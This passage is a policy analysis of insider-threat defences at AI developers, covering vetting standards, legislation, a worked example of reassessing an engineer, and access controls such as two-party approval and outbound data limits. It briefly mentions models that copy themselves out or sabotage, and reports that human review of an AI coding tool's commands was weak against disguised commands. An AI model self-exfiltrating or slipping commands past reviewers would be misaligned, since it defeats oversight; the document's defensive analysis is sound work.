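The most detailed scheme comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI developers and government. SL5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels and is meant to withstand the most capable states. Current best practice at leading developers does not reach that level, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

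*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would give every job one of five sensitivity levels, depending on its access to protected models and critical systems. Each level adds to the duties of the one below it.

| Level | What the employee agrees to | Checks and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Secrecy and monitoring | Disclosure form, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits |
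| 3 | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | Closer monitoring |
| 4 | Notice of travel; two-person approval of critical operations | Interviews with the employee and references |
| 5, which includes custodians of the weights | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving | Interviews, and intensive monitoring of work on the most sensitive systems |

The company would repeat the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. It would also rescreen people when they move to a job at a higher level or when monitoring turns up a concern. Everyone would fill in a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modelled on the government's clearance questionnaire but limited to sources that a private company may lawfully use.

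If a problem arose at a random time, the average time until the next check would be nine months at level 1 and six and a half months at level 5. Because that difference is only two and a half months, most of the extra protection at level 5 has to come from the interviews and the monitoring. RAND's six-monthly screening would cut the average to three months.

The SL5 standard is a first draft, and developers are not required to follow it. Its acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement of everything in the document. The task force wants developers to have the option of reaching level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

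*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also recommends periodic vetting and a new check when someone's access changes significantly. It draws on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. The experts' list of the ten most important priorities includes two forms of hardware protection for model weights, but not vetting.

Just Security proposes three tiers of vetting. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists. People who query unreleased models, or test them for dangerous abilities, would face questions about their ties to certain countries. For the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards, the developer would assess factors from the government's adjudicative guidelines, such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability, and use a detailed questionnaire and continuous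 vetting. A private company cannot enrol its staff in the government's own continuous vetting system, so it would have to buy commercial record alerts.

### The EU Code, NSPM-11 and S. 5601

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign the Code must guard against insider threats, including models that copy themselves out or commit sabotage. The Code's measures against these threats include background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably get, access to unreleased weights. A single check at hiring would seem to satisfy that wording.

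Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, and xAI signed its safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories must also reconcile the Code with the EU's limits on using criminal records.

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" sharing intelligence on threats, improving data centre security and helping with personnel vetting, so the agencies could follow the order without vetting anyone. The memorandum does not specify whose records they would search or what they would tell a company, and it creates no rights that an employee could enforce.

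Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September 2026. It would cover companies that hold or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The companies must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did. Covered companies would report their policies on vetting, insider threats, access controls and theft of weights, and would have 72 hours to notify the Pentagon of anything that presents an acute national security risk.

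The bill would require a supplier to recertify, at least every 90 days, the information it had submitted, but not to recheck its staff. A supplier that vets engineers only at hiring could report that policy and reconfirm it each time. The reports would still let the Pentagon compare suppliers, which it could not easily do from what developers publish.

The bill might not cover Anthropic. The Pentagon left the company out of agreements with eight others in May 2026, during a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models.

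Banks has also described language in the annual defence bill that would require AI contractors to report potential insider threats, according to Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. The defence bill may be the more promising route because Congress passes one nearly every year. The act it passed in 2025 already requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI that covers insider threats, according to Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025).

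| Measure | Would it require repeat checks? | Legal force | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 draft standard | Yes, every 13 to 18 months | None | Version 0.1, March 2026 |
| Just Security's tiers | Yes, for the top tier | None | Published in 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Not clearly | Applies to companies that sign | In use since August 2025 |
| NSPM-11 | No | Directs federal agencies; companies may decline | Partnerships due by early October 2026 |
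| S. 5601 | No, only reports on vetting policy | None unless it becomes law | In a Senate committee in mid-October 2026 |

### An engineer who gains weight access in month 16

Suppose an engineer in California joins an AI developer to work on its chat product, with no access to model weights. In month 16, she is about to move to the team that runs the servers where the weights are stored. The table shows one way to reassess her and marks which parts come from a source.

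| Month | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | She passes an ordinary hiring check | Illustrative |
| 16 | The new access triggers a new check, with a disclosure form and interviews | Thiergart and colleagues; the questions are illustrative |
| From 16 | She reports foreign contacts, second jobs and travel | Thiergart and colleagues; the details are illustrative |
| Every month from 16 | Her access lapses unless her manager confirms that she needs it | Adapted from the nuclear industry's 31-day list; the automatic lapse is illustrative |
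| 21 | She reports a debt, and the company offers help before it considers removal | Illustrative |
| 29 | The company repeats the full check | Thiergart and colleagues |
| Any time | Someone outside her line of management decides on her access, and she can appeal | Adapted from the nuclear rules |

Thiergart and colleagues tie the new check to a change of role. Tying it to the permission to access weights would be safer, because people can gain access without changing jobs, for instance when a colleague adds them to a server group. The software that grants permission would block an employee on the chat product from the weights until a reviewer had recorded the result of her check. She would also sign the disclosure and consent forms that US law requires for a new background report. If she declined the check, she could stay on the chat product, which makes her consent more meaningful than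 if refusing meant losing her job.

The check might take weeks. The SL5 draft allows provisional access in the meantime if the company adds other controls. For example, the employee could work on the servers only alongside an engineer who already has access.

**Questions tied to the role.** The reviewer would put the same questions to everyone who joins the team:

- Do you work for, advise or own part of another company that develops AI or chips?
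- Has anyone offered you money, a job or an investment in return for information about our models?
- Do you owe anything to a foreign government or a company it controls, such as service in return for a scholarship?
- Is anyone putting pressure on you or your family?
- Do you expect to work from another country in the next year?

Each question covers something that could affect what she does with the weights or what someone demands of her. The fourth covers relatives abroad without requiring her to list them. Linwei Ding could have lied in answer to the first, but once Google learned of his company, it would have had a clear reason to remove his access without first proving theft.

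**Self-reporting.** Between checks, she would have five working days to report a new outside job, an offer like the one in the second question, or a continuing relationship with someone who works for a foreign government. She would report travel before leaving. The company would promise not to punish an honest mistake that she later corrects, because scientists of Chinese descent have described avoiding federal grants for fear of making errors on forms. It would invite but not require staff to report serious debts, partly so that the same rule could apply in New York.

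If access to model weights expires unless a manager renews it, an engineer whose manager forgets about her loses access, whereas with ordinary permissions she would keep it for years. The drawback is that her access could lapse on the night a server fails, so the company needs an emergency procedure, preferably one that brings in a second engineer.

In month 20 her partner loses his job and she misses two loan payments. She tells the reviewer in month 21. If she had said nothing, the SL5 schedule would have found the debt in month 29. A check every six months from month 16, as RAND suggests, would have found it in month 22 if the lender had reported it by then. The company learns of the debt sooner because she discloses it, so it has good reason not to make her regret doing so.

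The reviewer asks who the lender is and whether anyone wants something from her in return. The company pays for an independent debt adviser. For three months a second engineer must approve anything she copies, but she keeps her job, her pay and her access. The company does not offer her a loan, because owing it money would make it harder for her to resign or complain. Because the company learned of the debt from her and not from a consumer report, it can add the second approver without waiting.

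The reviewer would consider removing her access if she had lied about the lender, the lender had asked about her work, or she had tried to get around the second approver. The SL5 draft provides for suspending access when signs of risk emerge. If a developer treated every debt as such a sign, other staff would learn not to disclose theirs.

Much stronger evidence justifies a faster response. After OpenAI found the recording device in its conference room, it gradually limited Abdulrahman Alfozan's access to systems and offices. It then suspended his access entirely, put him on leave and took back his equipment, as Khaleej Times reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). OpenAI coordinated his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation. Restricting access gradually can preserve evidence, but each step may also warn a suspect.

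The reviewer would report to someone other than her manager, such as the company's chief lawyer. Her manager needs the servers to run, so he might excuse too much. He might also use a security review to get rid of someone he dislikes. The reviewer would tell him only that her copying needs a second approval until month 24. The SL5 draft already calls for a team that draws on security, legal and personnel staff.

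Checking records would take little of the reviewer's time. At the rate of new alerts in the government's programme, a group of 50 staff would produce two or three alerts a year. The reviewer would spend most of their time on interviews and self-reports.

If the reviewer removes an employee's access, she is told the reasons and can answer them in an appeal to two people who had no part in the decision, at least one from outside the company. They decide within ten working days. She has no access in the meantime but is still paid. If she wins, the company deletes the restriction from her file, much as nuclear plants must after clearing someone.

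### What a private company cannot see

A developer that runs this whole scheme could still know less about its engineer than the government knows about a clerk with a Secret clearance, because the developer has no access to banks' reports of suspicious deposits, border records or intelligence about foreign recruiters. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and list its adequacy first among their open questions. They suggest developers may need classified contracts, arrangements to share information, or new laws.

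Banks took a similar view in an October 2026 letter to the Pentagon, arguing that private industry could not deal with the threat alone. He asked the department to find out how developers control employee access and where their security programmes fall short, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. The letter cited the January conviction of Ding, a former Google engineer, for economic espionage, but the judge had set aside the espionage verdicts in August.

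Government records would help most in detecting an agent whom a foreign service had prepared before hiring, since such a person is likely to interview well. Delaney and colleagues still warn that foreign agents are hard to catch and that even world-class personnel security cannot remove the risk. For someone who turns against the developer after being hired, the developer's own access logs may well be better evidence than government records.

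Government help would also weaken the engineer's appeal. If an agency advises against giving her access and cannot explain why, the developer cannot check the agency's reasons and she cannot respond to them, even if the agency has confused her with somebody else. An official with a security clearance could review the evidence on her behalf, but NSPM-11 does not provide for this.

Some developers may also be reluctant to ask for help with vetting, because they would have to hand over the names of the people who can copy their most valuable asset. Anthropic, for example, might hesitate to give that list to the Pentagon while the two are in dispute.

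### Nationality as a proxy for risk

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations, according to Just Security. For more than two weeks, employees' access to the models had depended on their nationality, regardless of their conduct.

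Nationality matters under US export law even when nobody doubts the employee. Showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If the engineer in the example were a Chinese citizen and her new job involved such technology, the developer might need a licence before she could start the controlled work, however thoroughly it had vetted her.

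Just Security argues that vetting should depend on a person's contacts and conduct. This approach follows a rule in the US arms export regulations under which nationality alone does not bar a person from certain transfers. Instead, a company looks for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals.

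This is fairer than a ban, but in practice it can have nearly the same effect. Someone who grew up in Shanghai probably calls her parents and flies home to see them, so she has both regular travel and continuing contact with Chinese nationals. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. If a developer's 50 people with weight access resembled that group, about 35 might have similar ties abroad.

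Questions about obligations, offers and pressure avoid some of this because they apply equally to an American who advises a company in Riyadh and a Saudi who does not. The developer could also count how often it restricts staff of different origins. With 50 people, the numbers would be too small to prove bias or rule it out, but if every restriction in a year fell on Chinese staff, someone outside the company should reread the files.

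Fox reports that Banks has expressed particular concern about Chinese nationals in American AI companies. The concern has some basis, because foreign intelligence services do recruit through national and family ties. The PERSEREC database of spies includes only Americans, so it cannot show whether foreign staff pose a greater risk. But a rule based on citizenship would have stopped none of the 209 people in it, so a developer would be unwise to skip the questions for citizens.

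### Rivals that ask less

An engineer who dislikes repeat checks can apply to a competitor that doesn't run them. According to NDTV, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. If that is right, an AI company might drop its repeat checks after losing two or three valued employees, even if the checks weren't why they left.

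Most of the people who leave will simply value their privacy, but anyone paid by a foreign intelligence service has a stronger reason to go. Their move to a rival makes the strict developer safer at the rival's expense. If the two companies' models are about equally capable, the intelligence service will be satisfied with either, and the checks will have moved the risk without reducing it much.

The SL5 draft would add post-employment restrictions for the most sensitive jobs. In California, these could protect secrets but could not usually stop an engineer from joining a competitor. A developer might do better to keep the scheme small. If it reassesses 50 people out of thousands, few employees have a reason to quit over it, and those who decline weight access can keep their current jobs. After the arrest at OpenAI, researchers called for tighter controls on what employees can access (DiMolfetta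 and Croxton, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, 2026). Such controls would also mean fewer people need vetting.

A common minimum standard would address the problem more directly, as it does for nuclear plants. The EU Code comes closest, but it does not bind Meta and probably does not require repeat checks. S. 5601 would show the Pentagon which suppliers have looser requirements for staff, but would not make those suppliers tighten them. The Pentagon could then favour stricter suppliers when it awards contracts, and that preference might matter more to a developer than losing a few engineers.

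Developers could also agree on a vetting standard among themselves, though competitors who coordinate on how they treat staff risk breaking antitrust law. Senator Jim Banks and other members of Congress have proposed the CATS Act, which would make it easier for AI companies to share information about threats. Supporters quoted by his office mention cyber attacks, foreign adversaries and common standards (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). A shared vetting standard might fit the Act's purpose, but a shared list of engineers who had failed vetting would be much harder to justify.

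## Limiting what any one employee can do with model weights

Vetting is meant to identify people who might misuse their access. Access design reduces what each person could do, whether or not the vetting was right about them. For example, it can stop an engineer from copying a model alone, though it can't reveal that she has a secret lender. It also requires no information about her debts, friends or nationality, so it avoids many of the legal problems of repeat checks.

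### How much a smaller group helps

Suppose that in a given year, one in 500 people with weight access would be willing to steal the weights, and that each person's willingness is independent of everyone else's. Both assumptions are invented. The table shows the chance that a group contains enough willing people to carry out a theft.

| People with access | If one person can act alone | If two must cooperate |
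|---|---|---|
| 500 | 63% | 26% |
| 50 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 4% | 0.07% |

Cutting the group from 500 to 50 lowers the chance from 63 to about 10 percent. To get the same result from vetting alone, the company would have to find and remove nine out of ten willing thieves among the 500, and there is no published evidence that any vetting programme can do that. The last column understates the risk, because a recruiter can approach two friends, and a thief can deceive a colleague instead of recruiting one.

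In 2024, RAND advised developers to reduce the number of people with weight access and keep all copies on a few closely monitored systems. But in the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the SL5 Task Force, said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their own laptops. She estimated that most leading developers were completing the second of RAND's five security levels and moving towards the third, which is the lowest level meant to stop insiders. Her estimate was informal because companies do not publish their levels.

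Anthropic has since adopted part of RAND's advice. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security effort that began in early April. The effort reduced the number of accounts with standing access, meaning permission that is always open, to systems that contain model weights or customer data. The reduction covered automated accounts as well as human ones, which matters because an employee who controls a program may be able to use its permissions. Anthropic did not publish the number of accounts before or after, so outsiders cannot compare them with RAND's limits.

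The cut in access was only one part of a larger effort, for which Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their earlier work.

### Approval by a second person

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard includes a version of the two-person rule, which Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls two-party control. An employee who needs access to weights must identify herself with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. Her permission expires after a limited period.

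Requiring a physical key and an approver for access to the weights hinders the simplest kind of theft, in which someone with permanent permission copies them while nobody is looking. It also makes a stolen password much less useful, because the thief would still need the key and the approver.

The rule slows urgent work most. An engineer repairing a server at three in the morning has to wake someone up to approve the request. Routine requests are less disruptive. If 50 people each made two requests a week and each request took an approver five minutes, approvals would take a little over eight hours a week in total, though approvers might lose more time than that to the interruptions.

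Approvers may also stop paying attention. Anthropic has seen this among employees who review commands before its AI coding tool runs them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that this review seemed weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. Reviewers had probably become less careful because almost none of the commands were malicious. Nearly all requests for weight access are presumably honest too, so approvers could easily become less careful in the same way.

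A developer could reduce this problem by having software choose the approver at random. If one of an engineer's 49 colleagues approves everything without reading it, she would then have about a 2 percent chance of getting him, whereas she could go straight to him if she chose her own approver. Someone could also check a sample of requests afterwards, since the approver sees the reason she gave but not necessarily what she did.

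### Limits on outbound data

A model's weights are far larger than most of the data that leaves a company. In May 2025, Anthropic explained that it limits how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need either a long time or an unusual amount of traffic, which security systems can detect and block.

The time needed to copy out a weight file is its size divided by the transfer rate. At 10 megabytes per second, a hypothetical file of 2 terabytes (2 million megabytes) would take 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. Colleagues would probably notice a thief who used the whole limit, because their own transfers would have no bandwidth left, so the last column shows a more cautious thief who uses a tenth of the limit.

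| Outbound limit | Time using the whole limit | Time using a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 megabytes per second | 33 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| 100 megabytes per second | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days |
| 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 231 days |

At the highest limit, a thief could copy the whole file before anyone had read the first alert. At the lowest, security staff would have more than three weeks to notice the transfer and stop it. Suppose the thief copies at the maximum rate allowed and staff have a 20 percent chance of noticing each day. Their chance of catching the thief before the copy is complete is about 40 percent at 10 megabytes per second and more than 99 percent at 1 megabyte per second. The extra weeks make no difference if their tools can't detect the transfer at all.

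Copying the file must also take long enough for someone to act on an alert. If a company took 13 days to review an alert, as the Department of Homeland Security did, it would be too late to stop a copy running at 10 megabytes per second but could still stop one running at 1 megabyte per second.

Low limits are possible because a language model's answers are small. An answer of 1,000 words is about 6 kilobytes of text, so a limit of 10 megabytes per second would still allow more than 1,600 such answers a second. The limits mainly slow people who have a good reason to move large files. At 1 megabyte per second, sending the same model to a new data centre would also take 23 days, so the company would need a way to approve exceptions.

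Anthropic has not published its actual limits on data transfer speed. In May 2025 it called them preliminary and said it expected to lower them over time until stealing weights undetected would be very difficult. By August 2026, Anthropic had also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, which closes unapproved routes, while the speed limits slow theft through approved ones. Another control, which Anthropic described in February, prevents anyone from saving weights to cloud storage outside the protected area.

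Outbound limits do little to protect small files. Linwei Ding took more than 500 files from Google. If they totaled 1 gigabyte, they would have passed through a limit of 1 megabyte per second in 17 minutes. The limits also do not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

### Approved software and access logs

Anthropic lets only approved software run on employees' devices. This makes it harder for an insider to install a program that secretly copies files or lets an outsider control the laptop. It also protects honest employees who open an infected attachment, although Anthropic claims only that it blocks "less sophisticated malware". The drawback is that researchers have to wait for approval before trying a new tool.

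Software restrictions would probably not have stopped Ding, who allegedly used the Notes application already on his work laptop. Two of Anthropic's other controls might have hindered someone in his position more. Only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain weights, and sensitive operations fail if requested from outside approved network locations. An engineer who was secretly in Beijing while a colleague scanned his badge could not easily have opened the weights from there.

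Anthropic collects its access logs in one place and runs software that looks for unusual patterns. An insider who knows this has more reason to fear being caught. The logs are more useful with two-party control. If each grant of access to the weights has a stated reason and an expiry time, there are fewer sessions to examine, and it is easier to spot one that does not match its stated reason.

Logging barely slows engineers' work until it produces an alert, when somebody has to investigate and the engineer may have to explain her actions. In May 2025, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent it had expected to need. Reviewers can also mistake valid alerts for false alarms. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that reviewers had done this with some automated warnings about flawed training tasks, so the tasks stayed in use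 longer than they should have. Those warnings concerned the behaviour of models, but a busy reviewer could make the same mistake with an alert about a colleague.

### The insiders Anthropic excludes

Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are not meant to cover "sophisticated insiders", the employees best placed to steal its model weights. These employees have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. The protections are meant to cover basic insiders, who have no such access, but not insiders working for a state.

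The definition of a sophisticated insider depends on access, not skill, so it would include every engineer in a reassessment scheme for staff with weight access. Two-party control applies to these insiders and very likely makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic does not promise that it would stop them.

In May 2025, Anthropic said it would continue to improve its protection against more sophisticated insiders. Its protections still excluded them 15 months later, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary on ai.rud.is. Anthropic wrote in the report being summarized that no developer of the most advanced models could yet stop such insiders or the most capable state attackers.

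Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it would like every developer to be required to do. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic recommends a higher standard for the whole industry, which is RAND's fourth security level, with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

Outsiders also cannot tell how completely the existing controls apply. In 2025 Anthropic was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses". Its August 2026 report lists ten controls on weights, but the company removed its caveats about six of them from the public version without identifying which six, as ai.rud.is points out. Withholding these details is reasonable because a list of gaps would help a thief, but it means that any control on the list could have an exception, whether trivial or large.

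### Project separation at OpenAI

Many of the secrets a rival would want from an AI developer are far smaller than a weight file. A new training method may take up only "a couple lines of code", which makes it even harder to protect than weights. Approval rules for weights and limits on outbound data do little to prevent theft of such secrets, but a developer can separate its projects so that employees see only what they need for their work.

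By July 2025, OpenAI had begun to limit what each employee could access, a practice it called "information tenting", according to the Financial Times. Wilkins reports in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that OpenAI reduced the number of employees who could see sensitive information, such as new algorithms and products, and restricted where they could discuss it. It also required approval before its computers could connect to the outside internet.

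Reuters gave a less reassuring account in a November 2026 article carried by NDTV. According to its sources, OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone who could read it could see even sensitive projects unrelated to their work. This wide access worried some staff. The repository's size and complexity may once have protected it, because a thief would have struggled to find anything useful, but AI agents can now search that much material.

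Wide access for staff also helps outsiders, because if every engineer can read the code, an intruder can read it from any engineer's account. The security company Hacktron AI said that in July 2026, three of its researchers broke into ChatGPT accounts belonging to OpenAI employees and reached some internal systems, including the shared repository.

OpenAI replied that the shared repository does not contain all its code, its models' weights or other critical details of the models. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and one of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work.

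The two accounts are compatible. If OpenAI's reply is accurate, a thief who copied the entire shared repository would not have a model to run, but might learn how OpenAI trains and operates its models. How serious that would be depends on how much of the method is in the shared code, which neither OpenAI nor its critics have described publicly.

Separating projects can make engineers less productive, because those who can read each other's code can reuse it and fix each other's mistakes. It can also make hiring harder, because AI companies use their open research culture to attract staff. Thiergart thinks that the extreme separation typical of secret US government programmes would reduce AI developers' productivity too much. A developer could still separate a few of its most valuable methods and leave ordinary code open to all staff.

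### Who still needs reassessment

Even if all these controls work well, some people can get around them, most obviously the administrators who run them. An administrator who could set the outbound limit, approve new software, grant exceptions and maintain the logs alone could raise the limit for a night and delete the record. Developers can require a second person to approve changes to the controls and have a separate team keep the logs. Anthropic requires extra review for some changes to code that holds weights or runs its security systems. These arrangements also need administrators, so a company can reduce the number of people it has to trust, but not to zero.

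Some of these administrators may work for another company. Anthropic offers its main models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online critique, points out that Anthropic has promised to withstand corporate espionage, which should include espionage by those three companies. A developer can write vetting duties into a cloud provider's contract but can't easily interview the provider's staff.

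Two people acting together can defeat a two-person rule, even if only one of them is disloyal. An approver might go along with a senior colleague's request, just as the Google intern agreed to scan Ding's badge. Reassessment can help if the reviewer asks approvers whether anyone has pressured them to approve something they did not understand.

Information can bypass all of these systems if someone remembers it, overhears it, or records it with a device like the one in OpenAI's conference room. For example, a researcher can memorise a training method and describe it over dinner. Separating projects reduces how much each person knows, but people still have to know their own project's secrets to do their jobs.

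Outbound limits do not prevent sabotage, because a saboteur does not need to take anything out. Someone who can alter weights, training data or code could make a model worse or plant a hidden flaw. Thiergart warns that covert sabotage could be very hard to detect and might have only a gradual effect at first, while the developer wastes resources and falls behind. Having a second person review every code change helps, but the reviewer may miss a small change that looks like an honest mistake.

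Limiting what each employee can do with model weights leaves a smaller group for a developer to reassess. A researcher who can open the weights only with a colleague's approval, on a system where copying them out would take weeks, is much less dangerous than one who can copy them alone, so the company has less reason to look into her finances. It has more reason to apply full disclosure requirements, interviews and repeat checks to people who can change the controls, grant exceptions or alter a model without effective review.

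Suppose 500 people at a company have some access to weights, but only 20 have these powers. At the government's rate of new alerts, checking all 500 would produce about 22 alerts a year. Checking only the 20 would produce about one, leaving a reviewer much more time for interviews.

The group that knows valuable secrets may be much larger than the group of administrators. If 1,000 engineers can read an important training method in a shared repository, reassessing the 20 administrators would do little to protect it, and interviewing all 1,000 engineers every year would be expensive and unpopular. Moving the method to a separate repository that only 40 people can open would make the group small enough to interview.
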